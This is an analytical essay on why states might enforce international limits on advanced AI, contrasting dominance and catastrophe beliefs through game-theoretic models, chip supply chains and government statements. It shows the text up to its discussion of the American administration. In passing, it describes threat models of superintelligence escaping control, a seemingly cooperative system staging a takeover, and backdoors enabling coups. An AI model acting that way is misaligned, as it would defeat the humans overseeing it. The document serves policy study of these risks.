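# Dominance beliefs and catastrophe beliefs as motives for enforcing AI agreements

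## What are dominance beliefs and catastrophe beliefs?

An agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need enforcement, meaning some way to make states join it or comply with it. Governments could want to enforce the same agreement for different reasons. Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the computation used to train any AI system. One member exceeds the cap, and the leading AI power responds by cutting off that state's supply of advanced chips, the specialised processors used for such training.

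Two different fears could motivate the cut-off. The leading power may hold a *dominance belief*, that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a lasting, overwhelming advantage over all others, and not want the offender to be the one. Or it may hold a *catastrophe belief*, that advanced AI could escape human control or otherwise cause a disaster that harms its builder and everyone else, in which case the offender's project endangers the offender too. An outsider could not tell which fear motivated the leading power on the day of the cut-off, because the same shipments stop either way. The difference would show later, for example if the offender offered to stop on condition that the leading power also stopped, or if a close ally broke the same limit.

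The case is hypothetical. No publicly known agreement binds states to restrict frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), so nobody has had to enforce one. Most of the evidence on how the two beliefs would work in practice is therefore indirect and comes from economic sanctions, export controls on chips, and older treaties on weapons and the environment.

### Three doctrines about where AI is going

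Both beliefs come from a dispute among people who work on AI. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts the public statements of researchers, company heads and commentators into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement.

People who hold the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to eventually do most AI research themselves. Human researchers would then no longer limit the pace of progress, and if computing power or energy becomes the constraint, AI may ease that too by speeding up chip design and production. Whoever has the best system would also improve fastest, so a small lead would grow. The process would end in superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all domains that matter. The leader would use its systems for military research and acquire, for example, a missile defence that defeats a rival's nuclear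 deterrent, or a cyberattack that disables the rival's means of retaliation. It could then disarm everyone else with little harm to itself and forbid them AI programmes of their own.

Writers on the subject call that final position a *decisive strategic advantage*: a lead so large that its holder could overcome every rival's defences and keep that position. How large the lead must be depends on those defences. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, and several of today's rivals have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report serious doubts that any lead would be large enough. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents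 with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. If they are right, the dominance belief is false, but a government that holds it will still act on it. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded worry about a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

People who hold the extinction doctrine accept most of this picture, but they don't expect the winner to be able to control its superintelligence. They expect developers to build such systems before anyone has solved the alignment problem, the technical problem of making an AI act in accordance with its operators' goals. They think a system far better than people at planning would then get around any attempt to restrain it, and that most of the goals it might pursue would require energy and materials that people need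 to live. Some imagine a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative, while others imagine governments and firms gradually handing functions to AI until they can no longer take any of them back. Adherents most often predict human extinction, though Amadori and colleagues also include the collapse of civilisation and the permanent subjugation of humanity under this heading.

People who hold dominance beliefs and people who hold catastrophe beliefs both expect AI to become enormously powerful soon, and both think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could not be brought back under control. They disagree about whether developers will have learned to control a superintelligence by the time they build one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how both outcomes could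 threaten other states. A state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and every state's security if it loses control.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that anyone who holds a dominance belief should also hold a catastrophe belief. They reason that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that its makers are most likely to lose control when growth is that fast. This seems right as far as it goes, but it shows only that a decisive advantage and a loss of control become more likely together. A government with great faith in its own engineers can accept this and still expect to gain the advantage without losing control.

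The third doctrine, replacement, holds that AI will take over some or most human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Its adherents disagree about many things, including whether mass unemployment is coming, but they agree that sovereign states will continue to exist, that no single state will be able to seize control of the others, and that AI will not wipe out humanity.

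A government that holds neither belief has little reason to enforce an AI agreement. It sees no decisive advantage to keep from a rival and no general disaster to prevent, but it would still risk lost sales, angry trading partners, and perhaps a military confrontation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the best-known defenders of a view close to this one, argue against such efforts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that criminals and hostile states may misuse AI. But they think that trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of other hands is expensive and easily defeated, because adversaries can match the leading systems within months and one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo the whole effort. They would spend the money on resilience, such as finding and fixing software flaws or screening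 orders for synthetic DNA. Their earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, goes further and warns that drastic measures premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that essay's premises, including that progress in AI faces strict speed limits and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

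Kapoor and Narayanan do not object to every restriction. They call American export controls on chips a modest intervention of a kind countries routinely use to protect a lead in innovation. So a state that fears neither dominance nor catastrophe might still help withhold chips for commercial reasons. It would be an unreliable partner in enforcing a limit on AI, because it would lose its reason to take part once selling chips became more valuable to it than protecting its lead.

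The taxonomy comes from four people who work at Conjecture and ControlAI. ControlAI campaigns to prevent superintelligence, so they are party to the dispute they describe. The categories also fit statements better than they fit people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is cited in all three parts of the paper, as a source for the view that democracies must stay ahead, as someone who puts the chance of catastrophe (deliberate misuse included) at 10 to 25%, and as the author of an essay about a future in which AI transforms science while the geopolitical order survives. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the categories are porous. By their account many experts hedge across them, and governments presumably do too.

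A catastrophe belief, as defined above, is also broader than the extinction doctrine. A government holds one if it thinks disaster is a serious possibility, even an unlikely one, and the disaster need not involve extinction or a rogue AI. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI would count, because it would also spread to the population of the country that built the AI.

### From belief to motive

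Governments that hold the same belief about what AI will do can still want different things done about it. The dominance belief in particular is compatible with three motives, and enforcers with different motives will respond differently when asked to accept the limit themselves.

A government that thinks it can win the AI race may want the advantage for itself, in which case it will favour limits on others and seek an exemption for its own programme. A government that does not expect to win, or would rather not compete, may care only that a particular rival fails. It might accept a limit at home to bind that rival, and it might overlook a friendly state's continued work because it fears a friend's victory less than an enemy's.

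Finally, a government may want no state to have the advantage. A country with no chance of winning may dislike a world in which either Washington or Beijing could disarm everyone else. Even a likely winner has reason to hesitate, because whoever controlled the system could turn it on the state that built it. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of "snap coups", for example through a backdoor that an engineer has planted in the AI. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that even a perfectly controlled superintelligence would concentrate enough power to destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. A government with these worries could support a universal halt without believing that AI would escape human control.

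A catastrophe belief makes it much less important who builds advanced AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control as a "public cost" that threatens the developer and the rival alike, and find that a mutual halt serves each state's self-interest once states rate that cost high enough. On this view, a careless laboratory is equally alarming whether it is at home, in an allied country or in a hostile one. ControlAI accordingly wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere".

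Someone who fears catastrophe may still care who builds advanced AI first, because they think some builders would be more careful than others and want the careful ones to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety. He thought it could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues argue that this plan assumes, without support, that China would not attack while it was falling behind, that it would then submit or could be disarmed without intolerable harm, and that a victorious United States would still care about safety. These objections are strong, but people do reason this way.

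A state's policy is therefore a poor guide to its beliefs. A state may race to develop AI even though it fears catastrophe, or call for a worldwide ban only because it fears that a rival would otherwise win.

### Enforcement and the states it involves

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into rules that define what the parties commit to, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms for checking and securing compliance, such as chip tracking and on-site inspections. Enforcement here covers every measure that makes a state join the agreement or keep to it. The mildest is the loss of a benefit, such as access to shared AI infrastructure. Trade restrictions and wider economic sanctions are harsher, and force is the most extreme.

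*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the fullest published draft and follows roughly this order. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Members would first restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. If that failed, they would move to diplomatic pressure and sanctions (the longer version of the draft adds visa bans), and then, depending on the danger, to other means of disrupting those states' AI projects.

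The state that imposes a sanction is the *sender*, and the state it sanctions is the *target*. Any other state that has to decide whether to help, stay out or trade with the target is a *third state*. Third states can undermine a sanction. In the opening example, the cut-off hurts the target only as long as nobody else sells it the missing chips, and each potential seller has a commercial reason to sell. The sender can threaten third states too, but that would widen the dispute. The sender will do better if third states think it has a right to act.

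*Legitimacy* here means that other states accept the enforcer's right to act, whether or not they like the result. They may grant or refuse this acceptance on several grounds. One is procedure, meaning whether a body that the parties had authorised found a violation under rules that the target had accepted. Another is purpose, meaning whether third states share or at least respect the enforcer's aim. A third is equal treatment, meaning whether the enforcer is bound by the same limit that it enforces.

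An action can easily satisfy one of these grounds and not another. A sender might follow every step of the agreed procedure against the target while everybody suspects that its purpose is to protect its own companies. Or it might act alone and without authority against a project that really was about to end in disaster. The draft by Scher and colleagues would do well on one part of equal treatment, because the halt would bind the United States and China along with everyone else. Smaller countries would rate its procedure less highly, because those two would be the initial members of the council that governs the agreement.

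A sender that wants the lead for itself fails the test of equal treatment, because it aims to put itself ahead of other states. A sender that fears catastrophe can argue that enforcement also protects the third state, but this persuades only governments that share the fear. Amadori and colleagues expect a country that holds the replacement view to see extreme measures against another country's AI programme as unnecessary and provocative. Such a country might still accept a penalty on procedural grounds if both it and the target had signed the rules.

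### Who controls the chips

Chips are the obvious means of enforcement because so few companies can make advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging used in frontier AI processors. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, and the United States already controls what it may sell to China.

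No single government therefore controls the whole supply. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, says that no state other than the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI production. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says that even the leading powers will keep depending on outside resources and other players. If the United States were the sender in the opening example, it would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate, and their view of its motives could decide whether the cut-off worked. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States.

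A cut-off also stops only new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world holds 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company and only about 15% to an identified facility. Satellites reliably detect data centres with more than roughly 10,000 chips of the H100 class (an Nvidia model) but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues want to allow no more than 16 such chips together outside monitored sites, so detection would have to rely mostly on sales records, informants and inspections. They also estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a smaller hoard of chips is enough to reach it each year.

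Building the largest AI systems today involves a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, although Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AI has one. Koopmanschap and Barten think that states could monitor new production or even halt it. The bottleneck is much weaker for reproducing last year's capabilities, and it weakens further with time.

The American controls on chip sales to China are the closest existing measure to the cut-off in the example, but they do not enforce an agreement. China never accepted a limit on training, so the United States cannot point to a rule that China had agreed to. Other states therefore have to judge the controls by their purpose and by what the United States allows itself to do.

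## How does each belief change a state's reasons to race, stop or punish?

A state that fears both a rival's victory and a general disaster has reasons to race and reasons to stop. Which reasons prevail depends on how strongly it holds each belief, how far ahead it is, and what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps separate the effects of these factors. Roussel and colleagues use it to ask when a *moratorium* (an agreed halt to developing superintelligence, usually until stated safety conditions are met) would serve each state's own interest. Their model puts a number on each belief.

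### A leader and a laggard

The model has two states, one ahead in AI (the leader) and one behind (the laggard). Each chooses once whether to race or to pause. The winner's superintelligence is safe if the winner paused, and has a 15% chance of escaping control if the winner raced. But precautions take time, so a state that races gains ground on one that pauses.

A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W represents the dominance belief. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser does as well as the winner. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled AI and represents the catastrophe belief. C has no upper limit, because a state may consider the harm of extinction far greater than the benefit of victory.

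A state's expected utility, meaning its average payoff weighted by the probabilities, is then

EU = Pr(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + Pr(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

where s₁ is the state's own level of safety and s₂ is its rival's. Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. The first bracket is what the state can expect if it wins, and the second is what it can expect if its rival wins.

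A state with C = 0 still thinks that racing has a 15% chance of ending in loss of control. It values that outcome at 0, which is also the value of total defeat when W = 1, so it regards the two as equally bad.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is a measure of uncertainty. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to one's capability. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formula, though, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects the outcome. A "pause" in the model is a slower and safer route to superintelligence, and neither state can choose to give up building it for good.

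Each state would rather pause when C is above a threshold, and it has one threshold if the rival pauses and another if the rival races. The table gives the formulas for these thresholds, with s = 0.85 and B = (1 − s)/σ, and their values when the lead is 0.2 and σ = 0.1.

| The state pauses if C is above | Formula | W = 1 | W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, when the laggard pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | −0.38 | −0.69 |
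| Leader, when the laggard races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 1.35 | 0.18 |
| Laggard, when the leader pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Laggard, when the leader races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 | 16.4 | 7.69 |

The laggard's thresholds are much higher than the leader's because the laggard has more to gain by racing. With this lead, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice, so racing would help it little. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses.

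Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.
- In *Preemption*, both race, and no other outcome is stable.
- In *Trust*, two outcomes are stable: both pause or both race. Each state would prefer the mutual pause, but it will race if it expects the other to.
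- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

If W = 1 and C = 2, the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because C is above both of the leader's thresholds. The laggard races because C is below its threshold of 3.56, and the result is Subversion. If W falls to 0.5, the laggard's threshold falls to 1.28, so the laggard pauses too. It also pauses if W stays at 1 and C rises to 4.

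Without punishment, the laggard could be persuaded to stop only if it came to fear catastrophe more or defeat less. The leader has some influence over the laggard's fear of defeat, since W depends partly on how hostile the two states are and on how much the loser would share in the benefits of superintelligence. A credible promise to share those benefits would lower W.

Greater uncertainty about the outcome of the race also favours a pause. If σ doubles to 0.2, a sprint is less likely to decide the result, so the laggard's threshold at W = 1 drops from 3.56 to about 1.57 and C = 2 is enough for both to pause. The threshold also depends on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base that risk on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale, but the figure is a judgement. With a 5% risk, the laggard would keep racing until C reached about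 5.9.

The problem the two states face depends on the size of the lead. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, level states both race when C is below about 1.6. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the Trust world, where each needs reassurance that the other will pause. Once the lead exceeds roughly 0.13, Subversion replaces Trust. Reassurance doesn't help then, because the laggard already believes the leader will pause and races for that reason. The leader can't deter the laggard by threatening to race either, because it fears catastrophe too much to carry out the threat, so it needs another way to punish.

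### How large a penalty would stop the laggard?

Roussel and colleagues do not include punishment. The following extension, which is not in their paper, adds a penalty for the laggard if it races while the leader pauses. All other numbers are the same as in the example.

Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning by about 0.258, a gain worth 0.258W. It also creates a 0.0566 chance that the laggard wins and then loses control, which lowers its payoff from 1 to −C, a drop of 1 + C. To deter racing, the penalty must therefore be at least 0.258W − 0.0566(1 + C). In the table, the penalty is given as a share of the value of a safe win.

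| W | C | Without a penalty | Penalty needed | With that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Both race | 0.20 | Both pause or both race |
| 1 | 2 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.09 | Both pause |
| 0.5 | 0 | Both race | 0.07 | Both pause or both race |
| 0.5 | 2 | Both pause | 0 | Both pause |

The punishment the leader must impose on the laggard increases with the laggard's dominance belief and decreases with its catastrophe belief. In the two rows with C = 0, a penalty alone only turns Preemption into Trust, where the leader will still race if it expects the laggard to.

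These are expected penalties, so the leader has to announce a bigger one if it might not catch the offender. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of 0.20 has to be raised to 0.40. If W really is 1, a laggard that won safely would also be too powerful to punish. If the penalty takes effect only when the laggard loses the race, which happens 62% of the time, it has to rise from 0.20 to about 0.32. That favours measures that hurt the laggard before the race is decided, such as cutting off its chips.

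Cutting off chips also widens the lead, however. At W = 1 and C = 0, doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces the penalty needed from 0.20 to about 0.05, because the laggard has so little chance of winning. The cutoff works partly by making the leader's victory more certain, as a suspicious laggard would allege.

The accusation would be hard to refute even if the leader sincerely feared catastrophe. With W = 1 and C = 2 again, if the laggard races, the leader wins 62% of the time, the laggard wins safely 32% of the time, and catastrophe occurs about 6% of the time. If a penalty makes the laggard pause, the risk of catastrophe disappears and the leader's chance of winning rises to 88%. The leader's expected payoff rises by 0.37, of which about 0.17 comes from avoiding catastrophe and 0.20 from the laggard winning less often. In this example, a leader that stops and punishes the laggard out of fear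 of catastrophe still gets more than half of its benefit from staying ahead.

A leader that cares only about winning would support the same policy. With W = 1 and C = 0, its chance of a safe win is 75% if both states race and 88% if both pause. Such a leader could also accept being bound by the limit itself, because its threshold is negative when the laggard pauses, so it gains nothing by racing once the laggard has stopped. Since a leader with a comfortable lead gives up very little by accepting equal treatment, its acceptance is weak evidence of motive. It would have to give up more to show whether it fears losing the race or a catastrophe.

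Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C, which is an especially awkward assumption here, though they suggest that later work should let beliefs differ. Each state's thresholds depend only on its own C, so the formulas can be applied to a simple case in which the two states' beliefs differ. A leader with C = 2 must threaten a penalty of 0.20 against a laggard with C = 0, but 0.09 would be enough if the laggard also had C = 2. The leader's own fear doesn't reduce the penalty it must threaten. If it is unsure what the laggard believes, it has to allow for a laggard with little fear, and it will look harsher to one that is more afraid.

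### Is the race a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty would probably need little enforcement, because states that understood the danger would not want to cheat, and the prospect of war with a frightened rival might deter any that did. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect. They contrast their view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that states be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

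In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. Since mutual restraint is better for everyone in both games, they differ only in whether a state would race if it knew that its rival had stopped. If the lone racer in Katzke and Futerman's example got 11 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

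They say that it would not race, because even a lone project risks provoking an attack, losing control of its system and destroying the political order at home. But whether it races depends on the size of these risks, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They also assume that states care above all about survival, and count subjugation by a rival as a worst case alongside extinction. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, that is W = 1 and C = 0. If two such states are level, each has a 50% chance of a safe win when both pause. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time and wins safely 69% of the time, so it races. It would prefer to pause only if the combined risk of racing were above about 39%, rather than the 15% assumed here. A risk that high isn't absurd if it includes war and a domestic coup as well as loss of control, but it is a strong assumption, and a government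 that holds the dominance belief is likely to reject it.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of catastrophe doesn't stop a state from racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It expects a Chinese superintelligence to lead to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. If it considers all of these outcomes equally bad, it will race.

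Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, treat both games as possible. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

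(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If c is larger than this gain, the game becomes a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the expected gain is 2. Each country gets 6 when both keep to the baseline. If c = 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7, so it has a reason to cheat. If c = 3, it gets only 5 and does better by keeping to the baseline.

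The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore mostly about how large A − B and c are. A dominance belief makes A − B large and pushes states towards the prisoner's dilemma, while a catastrophe belief raises c and pushes them towards the trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and calls mutual restraint the rational choice for both the US and China.

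The RAND model and that of Roussel and colleagues differ on whose recklessness can cause a disaster. In the RAND model, one reckless country is enough to bring the full cost on both, so a careful country gives up its chance of winning and gets no safety in return. A country that expects the other to accelerate therefore always does best to accelerate too, however large c is. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger comes only from the state that wins. A careful state protects everyone if it comes first, so fear can make the leading state pause alone. Which assumption is better depends on how a disaster would happen. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone, the danger depends on the winner's precautions. If any careless project could cause a disaster, or if acceleration itself raises the danger of war, a lone pause achieves much less and the case for restraining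 others is stronger.

Roussel and colleagues also let each state move only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course. Abraham and colleagues examine a repeated version, in which each round has some chance of producing AGI and the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until it arrives. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. The threat becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because a country that cheats might win before the other could punish it. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain between states that expect superintelligence soon, as holders of both beliefs tend to.

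To punish cheating in a repeated game, states must also notice it. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because building it would require huge data centres that states could keep separate from their military computing. They concede that the problem would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less computation.

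### What if the winner's advantage is smaller than states think?

A government's estimate of W may be too high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to develop AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Progress may be more continuous than advocates of racing seem to assume, so that a country would need to be perhaps fifteen steps ahead to dominate the others, rather than one. Such a lead is difficult to achieve when followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, while only level five would reliably stop the best-equipped states. A rival that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

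An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could open a gap that large. But like Katzke and Futerman, they expect it to make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage. They acknowledge that none of these considerations is conclusive.

They then adjust the payoffs of a standard prisoner's dilemma. At first a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The dangers of a race reduce the 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the 4 to 3. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never the worse choice, because a state does equally well either way if its rival holds back and does better by racing if its rival races.

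Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue against racing on the grounds that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race, and that states could make enforceable agreements under which violating leaves a state worse off than complying, which would give careful states the competitive edge. Enforcement therefore has a role even for people who think the prize is overrated, though the penalty needed is smaller when W is smaller. In the worked example, a laggard with C = 0 would pause without any penalty if W were below about 0.22 and it trusted the leader to pause.

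Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to it. Either belief could make the threat credible. But the threat deters only a state that understands what its rivals fear, and a government that thinks both fears are exaggerated might go ahead and be surprised by the attack. If data centres became too well protected for covert sabotage or cyberattacks, states could carry out the threat only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to delay superintelligence at best, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

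### More than two states

Roussel and colleagues model only two players, which is reasonable for the race itself but not for enforcement, where third states can decide the outcome. Political scientists have long debated how the number of states affects cooperation, and much of the debate concerns *relative gains*, what a state gains compared with a rival. If states care mainly about relative gains, an agreement that benefits both sides may still fail because it benefits one of them more.

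Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that this obstacle is serious when there are two states and much weaker when there are more. Suppose two states would each gain 10 from an agreement, and each subtracts the average gain of its rivals from its own. If they are the only two states, each nets zero and has no reason to sign. If there are ten states and the other eight gain nothing, the average gain of each signatory's nine rivals is only about 1.1, so each signatory nets about 8.9. Both signatories also gain relative to the eight states that didn't sign.

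Snidal added that relative gains matter much less if the game was not already a prisoner's dilemma. So if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers of the race, some concern for relative position should not wreck an agreement. But if the first-mover advantage exceeds the shared harm, as in the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma, that concern makes cooperation even harder.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) explains states' concern about relative gains by the constraints they face, without assuming that the concern is a basic preference. One such constraint is how much states would lose by fighting. According to an essay published by E-IR, an international relations website, cooperation becomes feasible when those losses are large enough to prevent conflict, and its prospects are poor when they are small. A state can tolerate a rival's extra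 gains if the rival wouldn't benefit from using them to attack.

On this reasoning, the dominance belief makes states care about relative gains. Nuclear weapons currently make a war between great powers ruinous for both sides, so each can tolerate the other growing somewhat faster. A government with a dominance belief expects superintelligence to remove that protection, so even a small lead by a rival looks dangerous. A catastrophe belief doesn't have this effect, because no state would come out ahead if uncontrolled AI ruined them all.

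The dominance belief also weakens Snidal's result that a rival's gain matters less when a state has many others to compare itself with. If China could disarm the United States, Washington would care little that it was still ahead of Brazil. Snidal allowed that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central, as they are in AI.

Joseph Grieco, who had defended the importance of relative gains, objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons why states might be sensitive to a rival's gains. In the same exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal offered a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed. The result seems sound for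 ordinary agreements, but it is less helpful for a technology that might let one state dominate all the others.

James Fearon argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) that when states arm to deter each other, the expense makes the status quo less worth keeping, which adds to both sides' insecurity. An AI race that neither side can win could have the same effect, since years of paying to keep up might make a gamble on ending the rivalry look more attractive.

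Additional states may also hurt cooperation if they can build superintelligence themselves, rather than only help with enforcement. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a moratorium rational in fewer situations, based on an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

Getting other states to help is a different difficulty, because preventing a catastrophe is a *public good*. Everyone benefits from it, and nobody can withhold the benefit from states that did not contribute. Each state therefore has an incentive to free-ride, meaning to leave the work to others. Abraham and colleagues describe the race as a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each country raise the danger for all. Punishing states that race is also a collective action problem.

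Suppose each of 100 states would pay $1 trillion to avoid an AI catastrophe, and that one more state joining a chip embargo would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Joining would be worth $1 billion to that state and $100 billion to all the states together. If joining would cost it $5 billion in lost sales, it will stay out, even though the total benefit would be twenty times the cost. A state may therefore sincerely hold the catastrophe belief and still not join, because most of the benefit would go to other states.

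A sender with a dominance belief has less of this problem. If it wants to keep the lead for itself, it gets most of the benefit of punishing a rival, so it may be willing to bear the cost alone. But it has little to offer third states, except those that fear the same rival, and these allies may also free-ride. The catastrophe belief gives many more states a stake in enforcement, but it also gives each a reason to leave the work to others. A very large state might still act alone if its share of the benefit were big enough, but it could not restrict chips this way, because no single country controls their supply. It would have to compensate other countries for their losses or penalise those that stay out.

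## Which belief do governments and their publics hold?

A leader that wants to deter a laggard has to guess what the laggard fears, because that determines how large a penalty it must threaten. Governments don't put numbers on their fears, so outsiders have to infer them from plans, speeches and negotiations. Statements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the American administration thinks mainly about winning and Britain's prime minister mainly about losing control. China's government is harder to place, because its officials call for human control of AI but also dismiss an American call for restraint as an attempt to hold China back.

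### The American administration

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, made "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security goal. It predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins," according to *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary in The Patriot Post. He has also claimed that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

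These statements may express something weaker than the dominance belief they resemble. A dominance belief is about an advantage that nobody could reverse, whereas a country that sets technical standards and sells most of the world's AI has won a large commercial prize that a competitor could later win back. Trump's "wins" fits either reading. The difference would affect behaviour in a long dispute, because a government protecting a market might settle for good enough terms of trade, but one that expected to be disarmed would not.

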